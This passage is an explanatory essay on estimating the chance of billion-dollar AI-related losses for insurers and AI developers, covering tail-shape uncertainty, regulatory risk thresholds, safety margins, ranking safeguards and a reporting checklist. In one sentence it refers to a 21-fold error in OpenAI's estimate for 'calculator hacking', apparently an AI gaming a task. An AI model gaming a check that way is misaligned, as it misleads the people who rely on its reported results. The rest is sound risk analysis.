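If the invented insurer knew only that ξ was between 0.5 and 1.1, a probability box would put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss between 1 in 42,000 and 1 in 97. Under a convex model, the insurer would prepare for the 1 in 97 chance.

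### The probability behind a decision

A Bayesian would reply that the insurer acts on a probability even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a client offers $5 million for a year's cover against a $1 billion loss. Ignoring costs and the insurer's dislike of risk, the offer is worth taking if the chance of the loss is below 1 in 200. By accepting or declining, the insurer acts as if the chance were below or above 1 in 200.

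The same belief and plausibility can give very different probabilities, depending on how the insurer converts them. If the insurer's belief in such a loss is 1 percent and its plausibility is 41 percent, C is 0.01, N is 0.59 and I is 0.4. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 1.7 percent. Another common conversion splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes and gives 21 percent. Choosing between them amounts to choosing a prior. Lohn notes that, from a Bayesian viewpoint, the formula treats ignorance as a prior of 50 percent.

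The Bayesian reply shows that a decision implies a probability, but not that anyone has evidence for that probability. But the insurer doesn't always need a precise estimate. It can calculate the probability at which its decision would change and check whether the whole credible range lies above or below that probability.

Policy wording can make this easier. In Gen Re's example of 10,000 cyber policies, a limit of $100,000 per policy for a shared software failure lowers the largest loss from $8 billion to $400 million. The insurer has $100 million left each year after ordinary claims, so without the lower limit it breaks even only if the yearly chance of the failure is at most 1.25 percent. With the limit, the chance can be as high as 25 percent. An insurer who thinks the chance is between 0.1 and 5 percent can't tell whether it would break even without the lower limit, but can with it.

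### Risk thresholds for AI developers

Regulators in some industries set a maximum acceptable probability of an accident, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for catastrophic accidents in American aviation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a model can do some dangerous task, the developer adds safeguards or withholds it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0 percent on whether it states its risk tolerance as a severity and a probability. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but sets no maximum probability for it.

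Suppose a regulator required the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss to be below 1 in 10,000. A developer could try to show this in several ways:

- By observation alone, the rule of three requires 30,000 years without such a loss. Running 30,000 copies of a system for one year is not equivalent, because a shared fault could affect them all.
- By extrapolating from smaller losses, as the invented insurer does, ξ would have to be below about 0.58. If it were really 0.5, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,000 losses, or some 170 years of data.
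- By a safety argument, the chance that the argument is wrong sets a floor. If that chance is 1 percent, the risk in that case must also be below 1 percent.
- By design, a developer can make some losses impossible, for example with a payment limit that the AI can't change. This is the most convincing method, but it covers only the routes that the limit blocks.

The estimate also needs a safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for one to cover weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit this margin. A developer who wanted to allow for a 21-fold error, like the one in OpenAI's estimate for calculator hacking, would need an estimate below 1 in 210,000 to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000.

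Developers also tend to judge each risk separately. If ten risks each just met a limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 1 in 1,000. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to combine harms as different as cyberattacks and discrimination.

Capability thresholds avoid most of these calculations because a developer can test what a model does today. They are a reasonable substitute while probabilities are so uncertain, as long as nobody treats passing the test as proof that the risk is below a stated number.

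### Ranking safeguards

A model with an unreliable total may still show which safeguard helps most, because an error that affects every option equally cancels out in the comparison. The invented insurer could compare three safeguards for its clients' AI systems. The first halves the number of losses, the second halves the amount by which each loss exceeds $1 million, and the third stops nine in ten of the losses that would pass $100 million.

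| Safeguard | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 710 | 1 in 97 |
| Half as many losses | 1 in 84,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 190 |
| Half the excess | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 180 |
| Stops nine in ten of the largest | 1 in 420,000 | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 970 |

The yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss varies more than 400-fold across each row, but the third safeguard is always the best. Of the other two, halving the excess works better than halving the number when the shape ξ is below 1, and worse when ξ is above 1.

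Leaving a risk out of the model can also change the ranking of safeguards. With a ξ of 0.8 and a common-cause event that has a 0.5 percent yearly chance, the total yearly chance is about 1 in 160. Halving the number of ordinary losses lowers it only to 1 in 175, while halving the chance of the common-cause event lowers it to about 1 in 260. A model without the event would show no benefit from a safeguard against it. The insurer should therefore trust a ranking only if it stays the same across the credible inputs and the model includes the failures that each safeguard is meant to prevent.

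### A reporting checklist

Risk scores can hide uncertainty and create what Ziosi and colleagues call a false sense of precision. They find no specific guidance on how to present AI risk estimates without this problem. An insurer or developer could at least report four things with any tail estimate. For the invented insurer they would be:

- The range across defensible assumptions. The baseline is 1 in 710 a year, and changing one assumption at a time gives anything from 1 in 99 to 1 in 76,000.
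- The largest observed loss beside the extrapolated one. The insurer's largest recorded loss is $20 million, so an estimate for $1 billion extends the curve to a loss 50 times larger than any in its record.
- The dominant input. This is the shape of the tail, or the assumed chance of a common-cause event if the model includes one.
- What the model leaves out. The baseline omits growth in AI use, common-cause events, losses that staff filed as cyber or crime claims, and the chance that next year's AI systems will fail in ways that no past loss resembles.
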